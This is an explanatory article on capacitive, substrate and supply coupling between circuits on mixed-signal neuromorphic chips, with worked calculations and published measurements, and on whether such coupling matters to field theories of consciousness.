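# Stray electrical coupling on neuromorphic chips and field theories of consciousness

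## Neuromorphic chips, stray coupling and the question about consciousness

A neuromorphic chip is an integrated circuit that imitates how neurons and synapses work. Some are fully digital and compute the state of each neuron as a number. Mixed-signal chips model neurons and synapses with continuous voltages and currents, and usually carry the spikes between neurons as digital events. The circuits on a mixed-signal chip lie micrometres apart on one piece of silicon, and they disturb one another through the insulator between wires, the silicon underneath and the shared power supply. Engineers regard this unintended interaction, called stray coupling, as a fault and try to keep it small.

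Neurons in a brain also influence one another outside their synapses. The currents that cross their membranes produce electric fields in the surrounding tissue, and these fields weakly affect nearby neurons, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Some theories hold that consciousness resides in the brain's electromagnetic field or in some other physical field. If one of these theories is true, the stray coupling that chip designers suppress might bear on whether a chip could be conscious.

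### One silicon neuron

Aamir, Stradmann and colleagues (2018), in *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array*, describe a neuron circuit that they built for BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University. It follows the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which a neuron accumulates charge, loses some of it through a leak, and fires when it reaches a fixed level. At the centre is a capacitor of at most 2.36 picofarads (trillionths of a farad). The capacitor and the wire attached to it form the membrane node, whose voltage V stands for the neuron's membrane potential. Between spikes this voltage obeys

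C · dV/dt = −g · (V − V_leak) + I

where C is the capacitance, g the conductance of the leak, V_leak the resting voltage and I the total input current. Input charges the node, and the leak draws it back towards rest with a time constant of C/g.

An incoming spike switches on a small converter in a synapse for 10 to 320 nanoseconds. The converter emits a pulse of current whose size depends on a stored weight, and the neuron's input circuit stretches the pulse into a slowly decaying current that flows onto the capacitor. If enough of these currents arrive close together, the membrane voltage reaches a threshold. The output of a comparator, a circuit that turns the difference between two voltages into a 1 or a 0, then jumps to 1, and a feedback loop pulls it back to 0 about 100 nanoseconds later. This short pulse is the spike, which travels to the digital part of the chip as an event and also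 closes a switch that clamps the membrane node to a reset voltage. The switch stays closed for a refractory period, then opens so that the node can charge again. In one published measurement, the node started from a reset voltage of 0.2 volts and fired at 1.2 volts.

The prototype had 32 of these neurons. The full-sized chip, BrainScaleS-2, has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits. According to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022), its neurons and synapses are analogue and run in continuous time, while spike communication and chip configuration are digital. Each half of the chip also has a digital processor. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) explains that this processor can read membrane voltages through converters and change the network's parameters.

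BrainScaleS-2 runs about a thousand times faster than biological neurons. *DYNAP-SE2* (Richter, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip that runs at roughly the speed of real neurons. It has 1,024 analogue neurons, and clock-free digital circuits route the spikes between them. The analogue and digital parts are closely interleaved. Digital memory takes up about a quarter of each neuron's area, while the soma circuit, which contains the membrane node, takes up only 1.6 per cent. Power lines and wiring, including 220 signals from outside the neuron, take up a further 28 per cent. *TEXEL* (Greatorex, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller chip that combines 180 analogue neurons with a clock-free digital periphery and has isolated power supplies for its analogue and digital circuits.

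Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, argued that a hybrid of analogue and digital computation makes the best use of resources, and that the brain probably computes this way too. The analogue part has a drawback, however, which affects nodes like the one just described.

### Why an analogue node is easy to disturb

A logic gate has to distinguish only two values, and its designers use this to remove errors. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the scheme using four voltages. A gate must output at most V_OL to send a 0 and at least V_OH to send a 1. It must accept any input up to V_IL as a 0 and any input from V_IH upwards as a 1, where V_OL < V_IL < V_IH < V_OH. The gaps between the output limits and the input limits are the noise margins. If, for example, V_OL is 0.1 volts and V_IL is 0.4 volts, a neighbouring wire can raise a 0 by 0.3 volts and the next gate will still treat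 it as a 0 and output a clean signal. Khanna (2024), in teaching slides from the University of Pennsylvania, calls this regeneration: a gate's output is closer than its input to the supply rails, the voltages that stand for a perfect 0 and a perfect 1.

An analogue node has no such pair of values to return to. Any voltage within its range is valid, so a disturbed voltage looks the same as an undisturbed one that represents something else. Another MIT OpenCourseWare lecture illustrates this with a picture that engineers encode as continuous voltages and pass through a series of processing blocks. Each block adds a small error, which produces a valid signal for a slightly different picture, and the errors accumulate. Slides from MIT (2023) show the contrast algebraically for an input V that passes through two stages, f and g, with an error ε₁ added before the first and ε₂ before the second.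 An analogue chain outputs g(f(V + ε₁) + ε₂), whereas a digital chain outputs g(f(V)) provided that both errors stay within the noise margins.

The quantities on a membrane node are also small. Simple arithmetic on the capacitance shows that 2.4 femtocoulombs, about 15,000 electrons, are enough to move the BrainScaleS prototype's node by one millivolt. *An Asynchronous Mixed-Signal Resonate-and-Fire Neuron* (2025) describes a recent circuit with two capacitors of 1.2 picofarads and bias currents of 150 picoamperes, and a current of that size needs 8 microseconds to shift such a capacitor by a millivolt. DYNAP-SE2 goes further. With the leak at its minimum, Richter and colleagues measured a membrane voltage that drifted by only 108 millivolts per second, which on their capacitor of 7.72 picofarads implies a current below one picoampere. At that rate a stray push of one millivolt would change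 the moment at which the node passes a given voltage by about 9 milliseconds. (The conversions are calculations from the published values and do not appear in the papers.)

Not every disturbance accumulates without limit in a silicon neuron. The leak removes a small disturbance within a few time constants, and the reset wipes out whatever remains. The comparator restores the signal much as a logic gate does, because it sends out a full-sized digital pulse whether or not the threshold crossing was clean. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026) describes analogue computation as robust "at final and decisive outputs" and digital computation as robust in every device, a comparison that fits the silicon neuron well. TEXEL also has a kind of restoration inside its analogue synapses, where a circuit slowly drives each stored weight towards one of two stable levels.

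The comparator cannot correct errors in timing. If a disturbance makes the membrane reach its threshold early, the chip transmits a perfectly formed spike at the wrong time, which often matters in a network of spiking neurons. A disturbance when the membrane is near its threshold can also cause a spike that would not otherwise have occurred. The node is therefore most sensitive just before it fires.

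### Stray coupling, mismatch and thermal noise

Stray coupling is any electrical influence between circuits that is not part of the intended design. That design is recorded as a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. A digital wire that runs beside a membrane node is not connected to it in the netlist, but a jump in the wire's voltage still moves some charge on the node. Engineers call the node that causes such a disturbance the aggressor and the node that receives it the victim.

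Whether an influence between neurons counts as stray depends on what the chip's designers intended. DYNAP-SE2 includes an optional grid of transistors, acting as resistors, that spreads an input current from one neuron to its neighbours. When Richter and colleagues sent a spike to a single neuron with the grid switched on, the membrane voltages of the neurons on either side rose too. This is not stray coupling, because the designers put the grid there, but the voltages alone would not show that. The BrainScaleS prototype is a less clear-cut case. Every wire has some unavoidable capacitance to its surroundings, and Aamir and colleagues planned to let this parasitic capacitance replace a purpose-built capacitor at the neuron's input once the lines grew longer. An unavoidable physical effect thus became part of the design. Physics alone therefore cannot settle whether an influence is stray,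 yet the designers' intentions presumably make no difference to a field theory of consciousness.

Engineers often group stray coupling with manufacturing variation and thermal noise. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on noise margins, for example, lists capacitive coupling with the other two as sources of voltage noise. This is reasonable for a digital designer who only needs to compare the total noise with a margin. The differences are essential here because only stray coupling is an influence of one circuit on another.

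Device mismatch is the variation between components that are meant to be identical. It arises in manufacture and stays largely fixed, so engineers can measure it once and correct for it through calibration. When Aamir and colleagues set the membrane time constants of their neurons to 10 microseconds, the standard deviation across neurons was 41 per cent before calibration and 4.5 per cent after it. In image sensors, mismatch appears as a fixed pattern over every picture, and *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) mentions that correlated double sampling compensates for it. Greatorex and colleagues instead reduced mismatch in TEXEL through circuit design and kept the rest, reasoning that learning can exploit it.

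Thermal noise comes from the random motion of charge carriers, so it differs from moment to moment and calibration cannot remove it. For a capacitor in equilibrium, the root-mean-square noise voltage is √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and C the capacitance. At room temperature this is about 42 microvolts for the BrainScaleS prototype's membrane capacitor, though the transistors around it will add their own noise. Mismatch causes far larger errors. Aamir and colleagues report that, even after calibration, leftover input currents were equivalent to shifts of up to about 20 millivolts in the resting voltage. When they compared a hand-tuned neuron with an ideal simulation of it, the membrane voltages differed by 45 millivolts root mean square, but the spike times were still similar. A silicon neuron can evidently work with errors well above a millivolt, which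 is a reason for caution about how much a small stray signal would change.

An experiment could in principle separate the effects. With the designed connections switched off, the experimenter would give a neuron the same input many times, first with its neighbour silent and then with its neighbour firing, and average the recordings in each condition. Averaging would reduce the thermal noise. Mismatch would be the same in both conditions, so subtracting the first average from the second would remove it. Any remaining difference that followed the neighbour's spikes would be stray coupling.

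### Field theories and the two questions

Ephaptic coupling is the influence neurons have on one another through the electric fields and currents outside their membranes, rather than through synapses. Like stray coupling on a chip, it bypasses the normal wiring. Laboratory work on brain tissue supports its existence. Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues are sympathetic to field theories, but they acknowledge in *The “Actor Framework” for artificial consciousness* that synaptic effects are much more significant in brain function.

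A field theory of consciousness places consciousness in a physical field, usually the brain's electromagnetic field, rather than in neurons or computation as such. Part of the appeal is that a field is a single object spread through space, which seems to fit the unity of experience better than many separate cells do. Percy and colleagues searched the literature in 2025 and found 21 theories that treat fields as real entities and give them a central role. They observe that, on such theories, a computer could simulate the field at least approximately, but the simulation would lack the physical properties that the theories use to explain consciousness. The best known example is Johnjoe McFadden's conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory, which also requires the field to act back on the neurons.

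Percy and colleagues examine three of these theories and conclude that all three rule out complex consciousness in modern digital computers, partly because these machines damp or shield their electromagnetic fields. They are more open about neuromorphic hardware. Under CEMI theory they recommend attention to neuromorphic computers, and under another of the three they point to brain simulations with analogue neurons, such as the BrainScaleS-2 system. But designers of mixed-signal chips like BrainScaleS-2 also try to stop one circuit from disturbing the next, so it is unclear why damping should count only against digital computers.

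Could stray coupling be the field interaction that field theories of consciousness require, and if so, does suppressing it rule out consciousness in the chip? Even if stray coupling could be that interaction, suppressing it might not rule out consciousness, because suppression only keeps the coupling too small to disturb the chip's intended behaviour, and some may remain. The chip's intended currents also have electromagnetic fields, so a field is not the same thing as stray coupling. No published study appears to have measured stray coupling between silicon neurons as a counterpart of ephaptic coupling, so any answer has to combine circuit engineering with neuroscience done for other purposes.

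Both questions depend on some field theory being true, which is a big assumption. Percy and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 theories they rated describe a specific mechanism for at least one aspect of consciousness, but that no experiment has directly tested and validated any of those mechanisms. Their ratings measure how detailed a theory is, not how credible it is.

Functionalists reject the condition. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning its relations to inputs, outputs and other states, and that any material will do if it has the right organisation. Suppose two chips process the same inputs through the same pattern of internal states and spikes, but only one has heavy shielding to reduce stray coupling between its circuits. A functionalist will say that both chips are conscious or neither is. A field theorist can deny this, since the fields in the two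 chips may differ. Stray coupling could still matter to a functionalist if it changed which neurons fire and when, because it would then be part of the causal organisation, as a synapse is. Removing it could matter for that reason, whether or not fields as such are relevant to consciousness.

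## Capacitive crosstalk between wires and circuit nodes

Any two conductors separated by an insulator form a capacitor. The wires on a chip lie in stacked metal layers, often less than a micrometre apart, so each wire has some capacitance to its neighbours even where the netlist shows none. When the voltage on one wire changes, the electric field around it changes too, and charge moves on the neighbouring wire. This disturbance is called capacitive crosstalk. Among the kinds of stray coupling, it looks most like what field theories of consciousness describe in the brain, because an electric field carries it directly from one circuit to another.

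### The size of the disturbance

Suppose that the victim is floating, which means that it has no conducting path to anything else. Let C_c be its capacitance to the aggressor and C_v its capacitance to everything else, all of which stays at zero volts. If V is the victim's voltage and V_A the aggressor's, the charge on the victim is

Q = C_v · V + C_c · (V − V_A)

No charge can enter or leave a floating node, so Q stays the same when the aggressor's voltage changes by ΔV_A. The victim's voltage must then change by an amount ΔV for which

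0 = C_v · ΔV + C_c · (ΔV − ΔV_A)

and rearranging gives

ΔV = ΔV_A · C_c / (C_c + C_v)

Engineers call this arrangement a capacitive divider. If the coupling capacitance is one per cent of the victim's total capacitance, the victim's voltage moves by one per cent of the aggressor's voltage step.

For example, the neuron circuit in *Harnessing Nonidealities in Analog In-Memory Computing Circuits* (Sakemi, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) has a membrane capacitor of 103.3 femtofarads, less than a twentieth of the capacitance in the BrainScaleS prototype. If a digital wire has a capacitance of 1 femtofarad to the membrane node and the wire's voltage rises by 1 volt, the membrane voltage rises by 1/104.3 of a volt, or about 9.6 millivolts. The thermal noise on a capacitor of this size is about 0.2 millivolts.

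The 1 femtofarad is an assumption and does not come from their design, but it is a plausible one. A wire 7 micrometres long and 0.3 micrometres wide, separated from the node by half a micrometre of silicon dioxide, has a capacitance of about 0.15 femtofarads by the parallel-plate formula. The field at the wire's edges adds to this, and several wires may switch together. With the same 1 femtofarad, the step would be 0.42 millivolts on the BrainScaleS prototype and 0.13 millivolts on DYNAP-SE2, whose membrane capacitors are much larger. (These figures, and the others below that combine published values with assumed ones, are calculations made here.)

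A neuron can also be an aggressor. When it fires, the reset quickly moves its membrane voltage away from the threshold, by 1 volt in the BrainScaleS measurement described earlier. If a neighbouring neuron has the same design and there is some capacitance between the two membrane nodes, the neighbour's voltage would move a little in the same direction, and so away from its own threshold. The first neuron's gradual climb before the spike would have pushed the neighbour towards its threshold, but the neighbour's leak may have removed most of that effect by the time of the reset. Stray coupling between two membranes could therefore act like a weak, brief inhibitory synapse.

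### Recovery and cancellation

Most nodes on a chip are driven, meaning that some circuit holds them near an intended voltage V_0 through a conductance g. The victim's voltage then follows

(C_c + C_v) · dV/dt = C_c · dV_A/dt − g · (V − V_0)

This is the membrane equation from the previous section with a different input, a current C_c · dV_A/dt that flows only while the aggressor's voltage is changing. After a sudden step, the disturbance starts at the value given by the divider and decays with a time constant of (C_c + C_v)/g. If the aggressor changes slowly compared with that time constant, the victim partly recovers during the change, and the disturbance peaks at only about C_c · (dV_A/dt)/g. A logic gate with an output resistance of 10 kilohms would take about a nanosecond to restore a wire with the example's total capacitance.

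A membrane node recovers much more slowly because its leak has to be weak for the neuron to integrate its inputs. In the example, the aggressor's step has the same effect as adding 1 femtocoulomb, or about 6,200 electrons, to the node. A constant leak of 1 picoampere, again an assumed value, would take 1 millisecond to remove that charge. If the leak instead starts at 1 picoampere and weakens in proportion to the remaining disturbance, about 37 per cent of the disturbance is left after 1 millisecond, which is one time constant. The circuit of Sakemi and colleagues has no deliberate leak while it accumulates input, so much of the error could remain until the neuron fires or resets.

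The recovery time under a constant leak does not depend on the membrane capacitance. A larger capacitor makes the step smaller, but a given current also changes the capacitor's voltage more slowly. The same reasoning applies to the timing of spikes. If a steady current I is carrying the membrane towards its threshold, the stray charge shifts the spike by

Δt = C_c · ΔV_A / I

On DYNAP-SE2, the slowest drift that Richter and colleagues measured implies a current of 0.83 picoamperes. At that current, the assumed coupling would shift a threshold crossing by about 1.2 milliseconds, even though the voltage step is only 0.13 millivolts. The circuit of Sakemi and colleagues uses much larger currents. If its membrane moves through 0.9 volts in a phase of 1 microsecond, the 9.6-millivolt step shifts the spike by about 11 nanoseconds. That shift would still be noticeable, because the spike times in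 their best model differ from those in their circuit simulation by only 2 nanoseconds root mean square.

Digital signals usually return to their starting level, which limits the damage. When the wire in the example rises, it raises the membrane by 9.6 millivolts, and when it falls, it lowers the membrane by the same amount. The two changes do not cancel perfectly, because the leak removes a little of the disturbance in between. A pulse of length w leaves a residue of −ΔV · (1 − exp(−w/τ)), where τ is the membrane time constant. With a pulse of 100 nanoseconds and a time constant of 1 millisecond, the residue is about 1 microvolt. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *An Electromagnetic Perspective of Artificial Intelligence Neuromorphic Chips*, similarly expect spiking circuits to tolerate transient disturbances well, because a neuron's behaviour depends on its inputs over a window of time.

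The cancellation fails if the victim crosses its threshold between the two edges. If the membrane is 5 millivolts below threshold when the wire's voltage rises, the extra 9.6 millivolts push it past threshold, causing an early or spurious spike before the falling edge can cancel them. A membrane that climbs by 1 volt between reset and threshold is vulnerable only during the last one per cent of the climb.

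A reset can also prevent the two edges from cancelling. If the reset switch is clamping the membrane when the wire's voltage rises but opens before it falls, the first edge has almost no effect and the second leaves the membrane 9.6 millivolts too low. Finally, the calculation assumes that the circuit responds in proportion to the disturbance. Many analogue circuits do not, so a temporary change in voltage can have a lasting effect on their result.

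### Crosstalk in a floating-gate array

*Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this from measurements on artificial synapses. The chip tested multiplies a list of inputs by a table of stored weights, the main operation in an artificial neural network. It uses 16 × 16 grids of memory cells, in which horizontal word lines carry the inputs and vertical bit lines collect the outputs. At each crossing, a transistor stores a weight as charge on a floating gate, a conductor surrounded by insulation.

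Each input is a pulse whose length t_i represents its value. During the pulse, the cell where word line i crosses bit line j passes a current I_ij, which depends on the stored charge. An amplifier collects the charge from the whole bit line on a capacitor C, so its output changes by

ΔV_out,j = (1/C) · Σ_i I_ij · t_i

No wire touches the floating gate. The voltage across the transistor, V_DS, raises the gate voltage through a capacitance, and the fraction k that reaches the gate is the gate-to-drain capacitance divided by the gate's total capacitance. The cell therefore depends on a capacitive divider for its normal operation. But the gate also has capacitances to neighbouring gates and word lines, which the designers did not want. When a neighbouring word line becomes active, these reduce k and with it the gate voltage. The transistors operate in a regime where current depends exponentially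 on gate voltage, so the current falls by a factor

α = exp(−V_DS · Δk / (η · V_T))

where Δk is the reduction in k, V_T is the thermal voltage (about 26 millivolts at room temperature) and η is a property of the transistor. If η is 1.5, a drop of 2 millivolts at the gate reduces the current by about 5 per cent. The stored charge stays the same, so the effective weight is lower only while the neighbouring line is active. But the amplifier has added up less charge in the meantime, and nothing restores it when the pulse ends.

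Filippeschi and colleagues activated each word line alone and recorded the weights. They then activated pairs of lines and compared each combined weight with the sum of the two individual weights. The two would be equal if the cells did not interact. The difference was largest for the closest pairs on the chip, smaller for consecutive lines with a wider gap, and smallest for pairs with an inactive line between them. A drop in bit-line voltage could also cause a difference, because two active cells draw more current than one, and the lower voltage weakens both cells. But this drop would affect separated pairs too, so the larger difference for close neighbours points to crosstalk. Simulations that included the stray capacitances gave the same pattern.

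This comparison resembles the earlier proposal to record one silicon neuron while its neighbour is silent and again while it is active. The comparison shows that stray coupling on a neuromorphic chip can depend on the neighbouring circuit's activity. But here an input line affects a synapse, and the chip has no spiking neurons whose membranes could affect one another.

Crosstalk was also large enough to matter for the chip's results. Filippeschi and colleagues inferred the weights from the chip's responses to small images of handwritten digits, used them to predict its responses to other images, and calculated a signal-to-error ratio for the predictions. Including crosstalk in the model improved this ratio more than including the voltage drop on the bit line:

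| Effects included in the model | Ratio with weights inferred from digit images | Ratio with weights inferred from random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.6 | 25.5 |
| Voltage drop only | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Crosstalk only | 58.6 | 33.7 |
| Both | 67.1 | 42.6 |

With random inputs, the two effects were much closer. Filippeschi and colleagues caution that the relative importance of the effects depends on the data and may change with array size.

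They then used the model to predict how the two effects together would affect whole networks. The classification error rate rose by 1.9 percentage points in a small network that matched the chip, by about 15 points in LeNet-5, a standard network for recognising digits, and by 22 points in a larger image classifier. Crosstalk caused more of the increase than the voltage drop in all three. The two larger networks never ran on the chip, so their figures depend on the model's accuracy. Training that took the defects into account removed nearly all of the added error.

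### Memristor crossbars and sneak paths

Many neuromorphic chip designs store their weights in memristors instead. A memristor is a resistor whose resistance changes in response to voltage pulses and keeps its new value. In a crossbar, the memristors sit where the rows and columns of a grid cross. A voltage V_i on row i drives a current V_i · G_ij into column j, where G_ij is the memristor's conductance, and the currents in each column add up.

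The amount of crosstalk in such an array depends on its wires. According to Li, Ma and colleagues, resistance is the main problem in nanometre-scale wires, where capacitance and inductance are negligible. In micrometre-scale wires, resistance matters less, and capacitance and inductance cause delay, overshoot and crosstalk. Crosstalk is therefore not necessarily the main fault in a dense array, although narrower gaps increase the capacitance between otherwise similar wires.

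The evidence for signal distortion in crossbars comes largely from models. *Modeling and Signal Integrity Analysis of RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Chip Crossbar Array* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster way to calculate the unintended electrical properties of the wiring by dividing the array into repeating cells. For a 50 × 50 array, the method took 1.5 per cent of the time that commercial software needed. *Parasitic Extraction and Signal Integrity Analysis of Memristor-Based Crossbar Arrays* (Shameem, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a circuit model that includes the unintended elements to study voltage loss, signal distortion and changes in the memristors' values. It concludes that these elements significantly affect the accuracy of a neural network on a crossbar. This is weaker evidence about crosstalk than the floating-gate measurements, because the conclusion covers several effects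 at once and rests on a model.

Crossbars also have sneak paths, which are easy to confuse with crosstalk. A sneak path is an unwanted route for current through memristors that are not being read. Suppose a 2 × 2 crossbar has a voltage on row 1 and a current meter on column 1, to read the memristor where they cross, while the other row and column float. Some current can also flow from row 1 to column 2, then to row 2, and finally to column 1, through the three other memristors. If the target memristor has a resistance of 100 kilohms and the others have 10 kilohms each, the sneak path has a resistance of only 30 kilohms. The measured current then corresponds to about 23 kilohms, less than a quarter of the correct value.

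Crosstalk acts across an insulator and only while a voltage is changing, whereas sneak-path current flows through conducting devices for as long as a voltage is present. An ordinary circuit simulation already includes sneak paths, because they run entirely through components and connections in the netlist. It includes crosstalk only after someone has calculated the stray capacitances from the layout and added them.

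*Sneak Path Current Modeling in Memristor Crossbar Arrays for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) lists smaller noise margins and less reliable operation among the consequences of sneak paths, and *Ternary Memristive Logic* (2026) describes them as the dominant source of read errors in passive arrays with more than about 100 junctions. The usual remedy is to put a transistor in series with each memristor and switch it off when the row is not in use. Li, Ma and colleagues note that the transistor takes up a lot of space but also reduces crosstalk, since it is much larger than the memristor and isolates the cells from one another. Even a transistor that blocks steady current has some capacitance, so a fast voltage change can still move a little charge across it.

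Apart from crosstalk, a wire's own resistance and capacitance delay its signals. *Design-Technology Co-Optimization for NVM-based Neuromorphic Processing Elements* (Song, Balaji and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which the difference in delay between the fastest and slowest paths through a crossbar was about 16 times greater in a 256 × 256 array than in a 16 × 16 array. Such differences distort the intervals between spikes, as crosstalk can, but they do so even when every neighbouring circuit is silent. A shifted spike alone therefore does not show that one circuit has influenced another.

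### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce crosstalk is to move the wires apart. In the floating-gate measurements, consecutive word lines interacted less where the gap between them was wider. But wider gaps take up space, which is scarce on densely wired chips like DYNAP-SE2.

Where there is no room to separate the wires, designers can put grounded metal between them. The neuron of Sakemi and colleagues uses its membrane capacitor for this purpose. They designed the circuit for a manufacturing process with five metal layers, and digital control signals run along the third. The capacitor is 7 micrometres square and has a grounded plate in the fourth layer and a plate in the fifth that serves as the membrane node. The grounded plate therefore lies between the digital wires and the membrane. When a digital voltage changes, most of the field from the wire ends on the grounded plate,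 and the charge it displaces flows to ground.

This shield adds almost nothing to the design, since the capacitor needs two plates anyway. If the designers had swapped the plates, the membrane would have faced the digital wires directly. A separate shield would use metal that could otherwise carry signals. It would also add capacitance between the digital wires and ground, so switching a wire would take more energy. The design has a second safeguard in the circuit that discharges the membrane. There, a transistor with a constant gate voltage helps to isolate the membrane from a digital control signal.

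Sakemi and colleagues say that the grounded plate effectively suppresses the coupling, but they do not report how much remains, and their results come from simulations of the finished layout rather than from a manufactured chip. A simulation can miss crosstalk if it treats a shield as perfect, because a field can reach around the shield's edges. In the floating-gate study, Filippeschi and colleagues calculated stray capacitances with software that treated a metal conductor between a gate and a more distant word line as blocking the coupling completely. Some coupling remained, so they had to estimate the missing capacitance with a separate simulation of the electric field.

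Differential signalling represents a value by the difference between the voltages on two wires. A disturbance that affects both wires equally disappears when the circuit subtracts one voltage from the other. The method needs twice the wiring, and the two wires must have closely matched surroundings. It also does not remove every kind of crosstalk. The floating-gate chip represents positive and negative weights as differences, but crosstalk there multiplies the weights by α. If both parts of a weight shrink by the same factor, so does their difference.

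Crosstalk can also be reduced by pairing wires so that one rises while the other falls, because their effects on a nearby node partly cancel. Each spike in the layout of Sakemi and colleagues travels on such a pair, because the synapses use two types of transistor that need opposite signals. If the wires had couplings of 1.0 and 0.9 femtofarads to the membrane, a 1-volt spike would shift the membrane voltage by about 1 millivolt, instead of the 9.6 millivolts that the first wire would cause alone. The effects would cancel less well if one wire ran closer to the membrane or switched slightly later than the other.

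A larger membrane capacitor reduces the voltage step but takes up more space. At this layout's capacitor density, matching the 2.36 picofarads of the BrainScaleS prototype would take about 1,100 square micrometres instead of 49. As calculated above, a larger capacitor does not reduce the timing error unless the neuron's currents also increase, which uses more power. A larger capacitor helps most with brief pulses, because a smaller step can trigger a spike only if the membrane is closer to its threshold.

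Designers can also schedule digital activity for moments when it does little harm. The neurons of Sakemi and colleagues have separate phases for reset, accumulation and firing. A digital signal that changes during the reset has little effect on a neuron, because a switch holds the neuron's membrane at the resting voltage. Designers cannot delay spikes until this phase, because the next layer has to receive them while it is accumulating input. Chips whose neurons run continuously, such as BrainScaleS-2 and DYNAP-SE2, have no common reset phase. Halting their digital circuits to create quiet periods would delay spikes whose timing matters.

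These measures mostly protect analogue nodes from digital signals, which are the largest and fastest sources of interference nearby. A chip with good protection against digital crosstalk could still have some direct coupling between its neurons. A grounded plate beneath a membrane node shields it from the wires below, but two such nodes side by side in the same metal layer would still have some capacitance to each other. It would probably be small, and designers could reduce it further with spacing or a grounded strip between the nodes.

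## Coupling through the substrate and the power supply

A grounded plate can shield a membrane node from nearby wires, but disturbances from the digital circuits can still reach the neuron's transistors through the silicon they share and through any shared supply lines. Coupling through the silicon, called substrate coupling, is easy to overlook because a netlist normally treats the substrate as a single point at zero volts. Real silicon has resistance, so its voltage varies from place to place.

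### From a digital gate to an analogue transistor

On most chips the substrate is p-type silicon, in which the current carriers are positive, and metal contacts connect it to ground. The source and drain of an n-channel transistor are small n-type regions in this substrate. The boundary between n-type and p-type silicon, called a junction, normally blocks steady current but acts like a capacitor when the voltage across it changes. So when a logic gate switches, the junction at its output passes a pulse of current into the substrate. A junction with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad passes 10 microamperes when its voltage changes by 1 volt in 100 picoseconds.

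Electrical disturbances can also enter the silicon through wells and ground contacts. Wells are the larger n-type regions that hold p-channel transistors, and a well's junction passes current whenever the supply voltage on the well changes. If many gates draw current at once and make the voltage on the digital ground line jump, the ground contacts pass that jump directly into the silicon.

The injected current spreads out towards whatever ground contacts it can reach and changes the voltage of the silicon on its way. In uniform silicon of resistivity ρ, a current I that enters at one point on the surface shifts the voltage at a distance r by about

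ΔV = ρ · I / (2πr)

if the ground contacts are far away. With a resistivity of 20 ohm-centimetres, the 10 microamperes in the example would shift the silicon by 64 millivolts at 5 micrometres and by 6.4 millivolts at 50 micrometres. Contacts close by would reduce both figures. (These values, and later ones that rest on assumed or combined figures, are calculations made here.)

The last step is the effect on an analogue transistor, for which the silicon underneath acts as a second gate. Many silicon neurons use transistors in weak inversion, where the gate voltage is below the level that turns the transistor fully on and the current is very small. If the drain voltage is high enough not to matter, the current through an n-channel transistor is

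I = I_0 · exp[(κ · V_G − V_S) / U_T]

Here V_G and V_S are the gate and source voltages measured from the local substrate, I_0 is a constant, and U_T is the thermal voltage, written V_T in the previous section. The factor κ, often about 0.7, is the share of a change in gate voltage that reaches the channel. Suppose that the substrate rises by δ while the gate and source stay fixed relative to ground. Measured from the substrate, both voltages fall by δ, so the exponent changes by (−κδ + δ)/U_T and the current becomes

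I → I · exp[(1 − κ)δ / U_T]

With κ = 0.7 at room temperature, a 1-millivolt rise increases the current by about 1.2 per cent, and a 10-millivolt rise increases it by about 12 per cent.

Thermal noise, like digital switching, can change the voltage on this second gate. *Distributed Substrate Resistance Noise in Fine-Line NMOS Field-Effect Transistors* (1985) describes how noise from the substrate's own resistance shifts the potential beneath a transistor and makes the channel current fluctuate. On wafers with a thin surface layer of different silicon, this added 25 per cent to the channel's own noise power.

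### How far the disturbance travels

The range of a disturbance depends on the wafer's doping, the impurities that manufacturers add to make silicon conduct. In a lightly doped wafer, the resistivity is high throughout and the voltage shift falls steadily with distance, roughly as in the formula above. Moving the analogue circuits away from the digital ones therefore reduces the coupling.

On a heavily doped wafer, the transistors sit in a thin, lightly doped epitaxial layer above a bulk that conducts well. Current from a digital gate flows down through this layer, spreads through the bulk, and can come up again almost anywhere. In an idealised layer of thickness h above a perfect conductor, the local part of the disturbance decays over a sideways distance of about 2h/π. The voltage of a real bulk also shifts slightly as a whole, and distance does little to reduce this shift. A neuron on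 the far side of the chip may receive nearly as much of it as one 50 micrometres away.

*Experimental comparison of substrate noise coupling using different wafer types* (Aragonès and Rubio, 1999) compares the same mixed-signal test chip made on different wafers. Substrate noise was about three times larger on heavily doped wafers with an epitaxial layer than on lightly doped ones.

*On-Chip Test Circuit for Measuring Substrate and Line-to-Line Coupling Noise* (Xu and Friedman, 2006) reports measurements over the distances that separate circuits within a neuron. The test chip had an epitaxial layer 5.5 micrometres thick with a resistivity of 20 ohm-centimetres, on a bulk that conducts nearly 700 times better. It carried 21 noise generators between 1 and 20 micrometres from a receiver. Each generator was a small n-type region, like a transistor's drain, whose voltage a clock signal raised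 and lowered.

The disturbances were too small and brief to measure reliably through the chip's output pins. A circuit on the chip therefore sampled the substrate voltage at the same moment in many clock cycles, added up the samples and converted the total to a number. Xu and Friedman moved the sampling moment in steps of 1 nanosecond to build the waveform from 32 points. They also took readings with the generators inactive to remove the measuring circuit's offset.

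The table gives their results for three generator sizes. The last column shows how much a transistor's current would rise, according to the weak-inversion formula, if the voltage of the substrate beneath it rose by the measured amount.

| Generator area (square micrometres) | Noise at 2.5 micrometres (millivolts) | Reported fall with distance (millivolts per micrometre) | Calculated rise in current at 2.5 micrometres |
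|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18.2 | 3.14 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 23.45 | 3.08 | 31% |
| 1 | 27.89 | 1.98 | 38% |

The rates of fall in the table are only rough guides. A generator of 1 square micrometre produced about 15 millivolts at 5 micrometres, roughly half the voltage at 2.5 micrometres, which is a steeper fall than the table gives. Every receiver was within 20 micrometres of its generator, so the experiment mainly measured the local part of the disturbance and gives little indication of how much would reach a distant neuron through the bulk.

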